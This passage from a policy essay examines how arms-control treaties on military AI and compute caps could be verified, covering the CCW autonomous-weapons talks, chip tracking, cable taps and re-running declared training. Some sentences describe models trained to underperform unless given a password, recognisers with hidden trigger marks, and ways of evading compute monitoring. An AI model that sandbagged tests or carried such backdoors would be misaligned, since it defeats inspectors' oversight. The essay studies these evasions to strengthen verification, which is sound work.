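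Proving compliance is much harder. If the model failed all 100 attempts, inspectors could put its success rate below about 3 per cent, but only for the prompts, tools and token budget they had used. The clause requires an upper bound on what the model can do, but tests of general-purpose models give only lower bounds. Seismologists checking the 150-kiloton limit had an easier job because their yield estimates had upper bounds as well as lower ones.

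Inspectors could try to allow for better elicitation by lowering the score at which they reject a model. In one of the experiments described earlier, a scaffold written by a stronger model raised a small model's average score by 42 percentage points. To keep models from exceeding 50 per cent after a gain of that size, inspectors would have to reject any model that scored above 8 per cent. That rule would ban many models that could never reach 50 per cent, and a better scaffold might still raise a permitted model above it.

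A government under inspection also has a strong reason to make its model look weak. It could train the model to fail the agreed tasks unless the prompt contained a password, or show inspectors a weak version and install a stronger one later. A government could even breach the clause without knowing it, because models can gain skills their developers did not plan. Anthropic, for example, did not plan Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software. Lamberth and Scharre warn that rules that states can break by accident are hard to maintain.

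### Training compute as a proxy

A limit on training compute can be enforced without testing the model. A party breaches the limit by using more than a set number of operations, and some of the evidence is physical, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models whose developers have extra duties.

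However, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) reported that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image network, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, with the requirement halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

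If a model takes *N* operations to train today and the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it takes

*N* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

For a model that takes 10^26 operations when the treaty is signed, four years of progress at these rates would give:

| Halving time | Reduction over four years | Operations then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 776-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 64-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 |
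| 14 months | 11-fold | 9.3 × 10^24 |

At the middle rate, a party that stayed exactly at the limit could train a model after four years that would have taken 6.4 × 10^27 operations at the start. Negotiators could lower the limit as methods improved, but they would have to agree on the rate, and estimates of it are very uncertain. A limit that fell 64-fold would also begin to cover ordinary commercial models.

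Software updates after training, such as better scaffolds, weaken the limit further because they can improve a model without adding to its training compute. The clause would not affect the drone's vehicle recogniser, because training one takes so little compute. Still, the strongest general-purpose models at any time tend to be among those trained with the most compute. A limit could therefore slow the leading developers for a few years, even though it could not keep any particular ability below a fixed level.

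### Platforms, uses and tests

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a treaty could limit features that outsiders can observe, such as a vehicle's size, weight or payload. The platform clause similarly limits something observable, the number of aircraft. A party would breach it by having more than 10,000 armed drones. Inspectors would look for evidence much as they did with missiles, although a drone, unlike a missile, fits in an ordinary warehouse.

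A treaty that limits the total number of drones would still work after a software update, because an update cannot add a drone to the fleet. But the limit counts every drone, whatever software it runs, so an army would have to give up remotely piloted drones to limit autonomous ones. If the treaty counted only autonomous drones, an army could declare its whole fleet remotely piloted and install the target-recognition software on the day war began.

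Armies can also switch to a platform that an agreement doesn't cover. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas released from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which Lamberth and Scharre consider technically allowed. A limit on armed aircraft might similarly lead armies to buy autonomous boats.

The use clause follows a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A tank is always a military object, so a weapon that attacks tanks is less likely to hit something that has become civilian since the weapon's owner chose the target.

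An attack on the bus would breach the clause if the weapon chose the target by itself. Journalists and investigators could film the wreck, but the wreck would not show whether the weapon or a person had chosen the target. The attacker could claim that an operator had picked the bus, and the only contrary evidence might be in the attacker's own logs. An update that added buses to the list of permitted targets would be just as hard for outsiders to detect.

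Rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances have a poor record in war, according to Lamberth and Scharre. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War by bombing only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. Learned weapons could cause such accidents regularly. In the earlier farmland example, more than half of the recogniser's reports were false even though it met its specification. A government whose buses had been hit might not believe that the strikes were accidental.

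A treaty can instead ban a weapon by its intended purpose. A 1995 protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, without limiting a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far. Purpose is harder to establish for a general-purpose model, because its developers did not design it for one task and its users can give it a new task by typing a sentence.

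The process clause requires the least information about what a system can do. A party breaches it by skipping a required test, and the main evidence is a test report written by that party. The report could be genuine and still cover only easy conditions. After an update, the party could avoid a new test by calling the change immaterial. The clause also doesn't limit how many dangerous weapons a party can field, even if it tests all of them thoroughly.

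### Inspection and secrecy

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) attributes this to a conflict between inspection and security. Each government must see enough of the other's forces to confirm compliance, but what it sees might also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war.

An agreement that depends on inspection can work only if each side can allow enough access to reassure the other without endangering itself. Coe and Vaynman find that failure to meet this condition undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the Cold War superpowers. Those three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

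The neutron readings that distinguished an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 met the condition, but it is harder to meet with the drone's recogniser. Foreign inspectors would want to run thousands of images through it to check that the drone does not attack buses. With the same access, they could search for a paint pattern that hides trucks from the recogniser. Inspecting the model's weights raises a further problem that inspecting a missile does not, because an inspector who copies the weights has the whole model.

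Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the severity of this conflict depends on two features of a technology. If outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors need to see less. If it is deeply embedded in civilian industry and the wider armed forces, inspectors looking for violations will also see many unrelated secrets. An agreement is therefore least likely for a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike and which is found almost everywhere.

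| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Place in civilian industry | Main agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Usually, although space rockets share much of the technology | Small | Detailed limits, some with inspections |
| Pathogens | Often not, because vaccine and weapons plants can use the same equipment | Large, in medicine, farming and research | A ban without a verification regime |
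| AI | Often not, because the same model can plan deliveries or attacks | Very large and growing | No treaty limiting military AI as such |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when both conditions are unfavourable. It bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, so an anthrax culture that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can be illegal in a weapons plant. The treaty has no inspectorate. A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

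The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Moscow did not admit the military cause until 1992.

From 1995, negotiators tried to add declarations and visits to the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk without catching cheats. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the proposed access was too limited to reassure the parties but still extensive enough to threaten their security.

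AI resembles pathogens more than missiles on both conditions. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think a ban on all military AI would be unworkable, but that limits on some applications are possible. Inspectors do have one advantage with AI, because training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen.

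### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

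The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combines a definition based on capability with rules on use and process. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It says that states should test these weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon chooses targets. It also says that states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning without human intervention.

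That text did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability". Each government would review its own weapons, with no role for foreign inspectors. The text encouraged states to exchange information about their reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for military and commercial secrets.

The draft of July 2026 was more demanding. According to the ICRC, it required that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable, and it called for tests in realistic and variable environments. It also required traceability and explainability. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, Singapore's delegate said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the draft required. The question was reasonable, because testers cannot plan trials without a required figure and stated operating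 conditions.

On 3 September, the day before the group's deadline, the chair circulated another draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records that some delegations did not regard the disputed terms as agreed language under the law of war. The chair had added clarifications to keep those terms in the draft. The chair had also deleted a paragraph on the manufacture of weapons, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

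The group adopted its final report by consensus in a session dated 4 September, which ran into the early hours of the next day. The report no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or to design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reports opposition from both countries, which prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

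The draft had never attached a number or a test method to "reliability", so losing the term changed less in practice than it might seem, but it also removed the obvious place for later negotiators to add one. Other gaps matter as much for learned systems. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed subjects missing from the report, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and the technical details of testing. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Until the group does, a government can field a reviewed weapon and then retrain it without breaking any agreed rule on updates.

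The report does contain a definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair stressed that only what a system can do matters, not the purpose it was designed for. The blinding-laser protocol takes the opposite approach.

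In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this definition, read literally, might cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. Governments might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. The difficulty arises in modern networks, where one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next.

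Another difficulty is that the same drone, with the same weights, can carry out both a mission that falls within the definition and one that seems to fall outside it. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. Only a system that chooses within a class clearly meets the definition. A drone sent to search a road for any military truck therefore falls within it, while a drone sent against one convoy seems to fall outside.

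Türkiye formally stated its understanding that nothing in the report requires governments to share source code or training data. Whatever its legal weight, the statement shows that the talks were far from agreeing on the access inspectors would need to check what a system can do.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The proposal failed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on a mandate to "develop" an instrument after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

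On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted that the parties had missed the chance to start negotiations immediately.

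About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters could then agree on a stronger text without Russia's consent, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. For a similar reason, South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere.

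### Rules without inspectors

An agreement can influence governments without inspections. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do not require formal inspections, although they require states to be open about destroying their stockpiles. They also find that whether an agreement is legally binding has made little difference to whether it succeeds. On that view, making the rules clear matters more than settling the dispute in Geneva over whether they should be binding.

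They argue that states comply mainly because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An agreement can help by making clear to both sides what counts as a violation, even without inspections.

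This argument is strongest when the other side can see a violation, because fear of retaliation does little to prevent a hidden one. Soldiers notice poison gas, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Armies gave up blinding lasers more easily than they would give up software that helps them hit a thousand targets in a day.

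Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and exchanges of information, are less demanding steps that governments take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet regularly to discuss incidents. Governments could agree on similar rules for autonomous boats, which might otherwise respond to a close approach in a way that neither navy expected. Such rules are comparatively easy to check because the crews on both sides can see how the boats behave.

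At the September meeting, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. India suggested that they share best practices. Armies that learned how others test their recognisers might improve their own tests and have fewer accidents. But governments choose what to disclose, and a description of a good test programme is easy to write. By Fearon's standard for signals, such a description is weak evidence of compliance.

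Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging yearly declarations about laboratories and disease outbreaks in 1987. Reporting has been voluntary in practice, and for decades most parties did not submit declarations regularly. The Soviet Union took part while hiding its weapons programme.

Unverified promises are therefore most useful when a government would gain by keeping them anyway. An army has its own reasons to test a recogniser properly, since one that mistakes buses for troop carriers may also cause attacks on friendly trucks. But a government that kept a promise not to develop better submarine-hunting software could put its own fleet at a disadvantage without ever learning whether its rival had kept the promise too.

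## Checking compliance with limits on AI

Suppose two rival governments have agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, and to declare every data centre that holds AI chips. No instrument can detect a training run from abroad the way seismometers detect an explosion, so an inspector has to start from the chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, one chip would need about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about ten months, while a site with 1,000 would need about eight years.

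*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out a detailed scheme for checking such rules. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The inspector must establish whether each declared job ran as declared, whether it obeyed the rule, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared data centres. The scheme is only as reliable as the inspector's weakest answer, because a cheat can exploit any one of the four questions that the inspector answers badly.

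The scheme has six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and sensors that record data such as power use, backed by re-running some of the declared work. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

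### Declarations and the chips they leave out

Each government declares who owns its AI chips, where they are and what the owners use them for. The first declaration is the hardest to check, because millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but only loosely, because a million chips could perform 10^26 operations in three days.

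Even a nearly complete declaration leaves a large gap. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A, a 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. The missing 1 per cent would be about 200,000 chips. If one government gathered them all in one place, it could reach the cap in two weeks.

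New chips are much easier to track. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and track each one to its data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

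A chip could also report its own location. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply that takes two milliseconds comes from within 300 kilometres. But if the owner extracts the key, another machine can sign replies in the chip's place.

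### What satellites and power records reveal

The caps in published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lower the cap, the smaller the site that could break it:

| Cap in operations | Chips needed to reach it in ten months | Power | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building |
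| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment can reveal a 10-megawatt data centre. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a cooling tower would stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

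Electricity records provide a partial check on compliance, because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night. Smelters, chemical plants and at least 137 American cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors can use the records to choose which sites to visit but not to prove a breach.

These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, for example by placing them underground or in a factory that already uses a lot of power. It could also split one training run across ten sites of 1,000 chips each, as methods for training over long distances improve. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers.

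### Inside a declared data centre

On arrival, the inspector reads the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, checks the seals on the cameras and looks for cables that are not on the plans. If 5 per cent of the declared chips were missing, 59 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Undeclared suspected sites are harder to enter. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. It proposes that anomalies in compute data should trigger one automatically. No state would then have to make the accusation, but inspections could also follow false alarms that a government might have recognised.

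Counting chips does not show what they are computing, but limiting the connections between them can restrict what they compute. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. To train one model together, the pods would have to exchange gradients, the lists of corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days at a megabyte a second. Training needs many thousands of exchanges. Text answers to users are far smaller, so they would pass easily.

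Inspectors can check this arrangement with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But it would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that exchange less data could defeat it.

An inspector can also calculate how much energy the declared work should take and use power sensors to look for an excess. A site with 100,000 chips provides 36.5 million chip-days a year. If the sensors can account for its work to within 5 per cent, the owner could hide 1.8 million chip-days, which is not enough to reach the cap. An error of 10 per cent would let the owner hide 3.7 million chip-days and reach it. An owner could also slow a training run by a fifth to make its power use look like that of a model answering questions.

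Cable taps collect more detailed evidence. The tap copies data as it passes but gives the inspector only a hash, a short number calculated from the data. Altering a single digit of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The owner keeps the data, and when the inspector later picks hashes at random, the owner must produce the matching data inside a sealed computer.

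The cables between chips carry so much data that tapping all of them might require redesigning hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes to tap only the link between a data centre and the outside world. A small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The proposal does not deal with undeclared chips.

Chips that signed records of their own work would reveal the most, but their owner or designer might tamper with them. Baker and colleagues report that 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD security features came to light in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion.

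### Re-running part of the declared work

A developer saves a model's weights at intervals during training. In one verification method, the developer also declares fingerprints of these checkpoints, along with the code and the order of the data. The inspector picks a stretch of the training at random, repeats it from the checkpoint where it begins, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

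Re-running randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work can catch an owner who disguises forbidden training as something else. To hide a breach at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner would have to mislabel 2.9 million of the year's 36.5 million chip-days, or about 8 per cent. Forty random checks, each covering the same amount of work, would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of the mislabelled work. But an owner might forge records of work that never took place and still pass these checks, and researchers are still developing tests for such forgeries.

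Rounding complicates the comparison. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A re-run can therefore differ slightly from the original even when no one has cheated, and an inspector who tolerates small differences may miss some cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly when a trained model is run, but the same would still have to be shown for training.

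The re-running also needs a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and secure the machines while the owner controls everything that leaves the room. A precedent from nuclear inspection is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from a warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes running each check on three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releasing the result only if all three agree.

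Engineers have started to build parts of this. The hardware firm Amodo Design describes its pilot re-running system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. An open-source project, *Fides*, has built a test version of a cable tap. *Fides* also reports Amodo's own progress review, which listed 4 of 17 engineering tasks as active and 6 as not started.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

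Large training projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. For a hand-picked team of 30, the chance would be 26 per cent. Teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

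Inspectors could meet employees regularly and in private, which would give whistleblowers a safe opportunity to speak. Interviews can also expose attempts to hide something, because a large group has to keep its story consistent. Both methods need the host's cooperation, but intelligence agencies can work without it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors. However, a government that relies on spies may be unable to share its evidence.

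### How ready the methods are

| Layer | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Owners or suppliers may tamper with them | At least two years for secure location reports, three to five for fully redesigned chips |
| Cable taps | Very large data flows, hardware that is hard to reach | One to two years to develop a secure device beside each chip, then a year to produce and install it |
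| Sensors and re-running | Margins of error, forged records | Early pilots |
| Whistleblowers | Small, loyal teams | Usable now |
| Interviews | Well-rehearsed lies | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Secrecy and deception by the host | In use now |

The periods in years come from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024. Seventeen months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed two of the tools as not existing at the necessary standard: chips that meter their own work, and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. One likely reason is a lack of funding. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in research grants for secure devices beside chips in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Installation would cost far more. The working draft aims to keep the cost of verification below 10 per cent of the cost of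 the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. For 4 million chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $12 billion and $1.2 billion.

Scher and Thiergart propose using physical access where the technology is immature. They estimate that inspectors could count chips and set up a register within a year, long before chips could securely report their location. Inspectors can check slow cables between pods before anyone builds a trustworthy cable tap. If all else fails, the owner can switch the chips off while inspectors watch. They make a convincing case that a treaty need not wait for perfect devices, but physical access makes the politics harder, because foreign officials would stand next to machines that hold some of a country's most valuable secrets.

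### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that, in a given year, power sensors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breach, cable taps 40 per cent and whistleblowers 30 per cent. If these methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they have a 79 per cent chance of detecting it.

False alarms add up in the same way. If each layer has a 5 per cent chance of raising one in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Over ten years it is 79 per cent. If the chance of a real breach in any year is also 5 per cent, only about 23 per cent of the years with an alarm would include a breach.

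The inspector could wait until two layers agree before making an accusation:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of detecting a breach in a year | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one layer | 79% | 14% | 23% |
| At least two layers | 35% | 0.7% | 72% |

A sensible treaty would use both rules, with one alarm leading to questions and two leading to an accusation. Baker and colleagues list escalating steps of this kind, from requesting clarification, to inspecting more closely, to temporarily shutting down the suspect chips. Governments could agree on the steps in advance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the "whoops" clause for slight breaches of the nuclear test limit.

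Suppose the cheating government trains its model at a hidden site. Inspectors install sensors and taps only at declared sites, so hiding the site defeats both layers. The chance of detection falls from 79 to 30 per cent, even though the equipment still works and still produces false alarms. Adding a fourth device to the declared sites would not help. If the hidden project ran for three years, with an independent 30 per cent chance of exposure each year, the overall chance of detection would rise to 66 per cent, but the model might be finished by then.

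The lower chance of detection also weakens deterrence. A government that cares only about the average result will cheat if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. To deter it, the penalty has to be about 1.3 times the gain if the chance of detection is 79 per cent, and 3.3 times if it is 30 per cent.

### Checking the weights in a drone

Little of this equipment would help with weapons in the field. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. There is also a technical problem. Suppose a treaty allows drones to carry only a declared version of the vehicle recogniser, and this version must not attack buses. An inspector has to confirm both that a drone runs the declared weights and that those weights behave as declared.

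A fingerprint works well for the identity check. The owner declares the fingerprint of the approved weights, and the inspector calculates the fingerprint of the weights in a drone and compares the two. A common type of fingerprint has 256 bits, so the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 2^256. The inspector learns nothing about the weights themselves, so the owner can keep them secret.

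An inspector cannot easily confirm that a drone uses the file he checked. The drone could store the approved weights for inspections and fly with others. The working draft describes a test for data-centre machines. The inspector fills all spare memory with random numbers, leaving no room for a second model, then requests randomly chosen pieces of the memory's contents and times the answers. A machine that has to fetch a piece from elsewhere should answer too slowly. Engineers have only begun to test this method. A drone has much less memory to fill, but its owner would have to let foreign inspectors connect equipment to a working weapon.

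Even a perfect check covers only the drones that the inspector picks, on the day of the visit. If 59 drones chosen at random from a fleet of 10,000 all pass, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 500 carry weights other than the declared ones. But the owner could load new software into all 10,000 that evening. Honest owners would also have trouble complying. Each retraining produces a new fingerprint, so an army that updated its recogniser weekly would have to declare a new version every week.

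### Testing an ability without exposing it

The fingerprint of a recogniser's weights gives no information about how the recogniser behaves, so inspectors need a separate test for that. Neutron measurements, by contrast, could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 because the readings reflected the number of warheads each carried.

In such a test, the owner wants to protect the weights, and the inspector wants to keep the test images secret so that the owner can't train the recogniser to pass. In a confidential joint test, both put their material into a sealed computer, which runs a program that both have examined and releases only the agreed result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which each party kept its own data private. Harack believes the method is ready for commercial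 models, but that a determined great power could probably break the security of current chips. For state secrets, Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both governments oversee.

If the recogniser classified none of 299 independently chosen images of buses as targets, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that it would misclassify fewer than 1 per cent of similar images. This is useful evidence of compliance with a rule that requires safe behaviour, but much weaker evidence for a rule that forbids an ability, because a system may be able to do more than tests reveal. The owner could also defeat the test by training the recogniser to classify buses as targets only when a certain mark appeared in the corner of the image.

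Even pass-or-fail answers can reveal secrets if the inspector can ask enough questions. Suppose only one of a million paint patterns hides a truck from the recogniser. The inspector could test half the remaining patterns at a time and ask only whether any truck went unrecognised. Each answer would halve the list, so 20 answers would identify the pattern. The two governments would have to limit the number of tests as well as the content of each answer.

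### A joint experiment like that of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions to settle a dispute about methods. A similar exchange could work for data centres. Each government would train a model of an agreed size on its own chips, while the other's inspectors read the power meters, tapped the cables and re-ran part of the work. Because everyone would know the true number of operations, the trial would show how large the inspectors' errors were. Some trials should include a secret extra job, to measure how often inspectors detect one, and others should have no hidden job, to count false alarms. At present the 50, 40, 30 and 5 per cent in the earlier example are invented, and negotiators have no real figures to replace them.

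The results would not last as long as those of 1988, because data centres replace their chips every few years and each new type would need a new trial. The rock beneath the Soviet test site stayed the same for decades. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A small trial of this kind would be a practical first project.

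An exchange would be much less useful for drones. Two armies could test each other's recognisers in a neutral data centre, but the results would apply only to the versions they brought. The armies might still learn how to run a confidential test, and whether its security holds when specialists from both sides try to break it.

### Objections and replies

The most serious problem for arms control is that many military models are too small to notice. One H100 could train a recogniser that takes 10^20 operations in about three days. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. There is no good technical solution, so governments that want to limit weapons that use these models would have to regulate something other than the models, such as the number of armed drones.

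Another objection is that a cap on training does not restrict existing models, which anyone who steals the weights can run. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside closely monitored data centres. Slow outside connections would also help, because copying out a trillion one-byte weights at a megabyte a second would take about 12 days, which gives guards time to notice. Neither measure can protect weights that a developer has already published.

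The compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, which threatens the whole scheme. At the middle estimate of progress, the cap would have to fall 64-fold in four years to keep covering the same ability, and about 160 chips could then reach that ability in ten months. Satellites have no realistic chance of finding a site that small. Baker and colleagues reply that verification can ensure that governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build such models, even though it cannot hold back an ability for ever. On that view, the cap is worth having even if it works for only a few years, but developing the technical layers would take up much of that time if the work began only after the treaty was signed.

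The last objection, from Friedman, is that no such system is truly "trustless", because governments must still trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. This was also true of nuclear inspections, where both sides had to accept the neutron detectors before using them. Fingerprints and sealed computers reduce how much each side has to reveal, and Harack notes that experts can examine a program line by line, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory. Friedman's stronger point is that monitoring can detect a breach but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once it believes it is winning.
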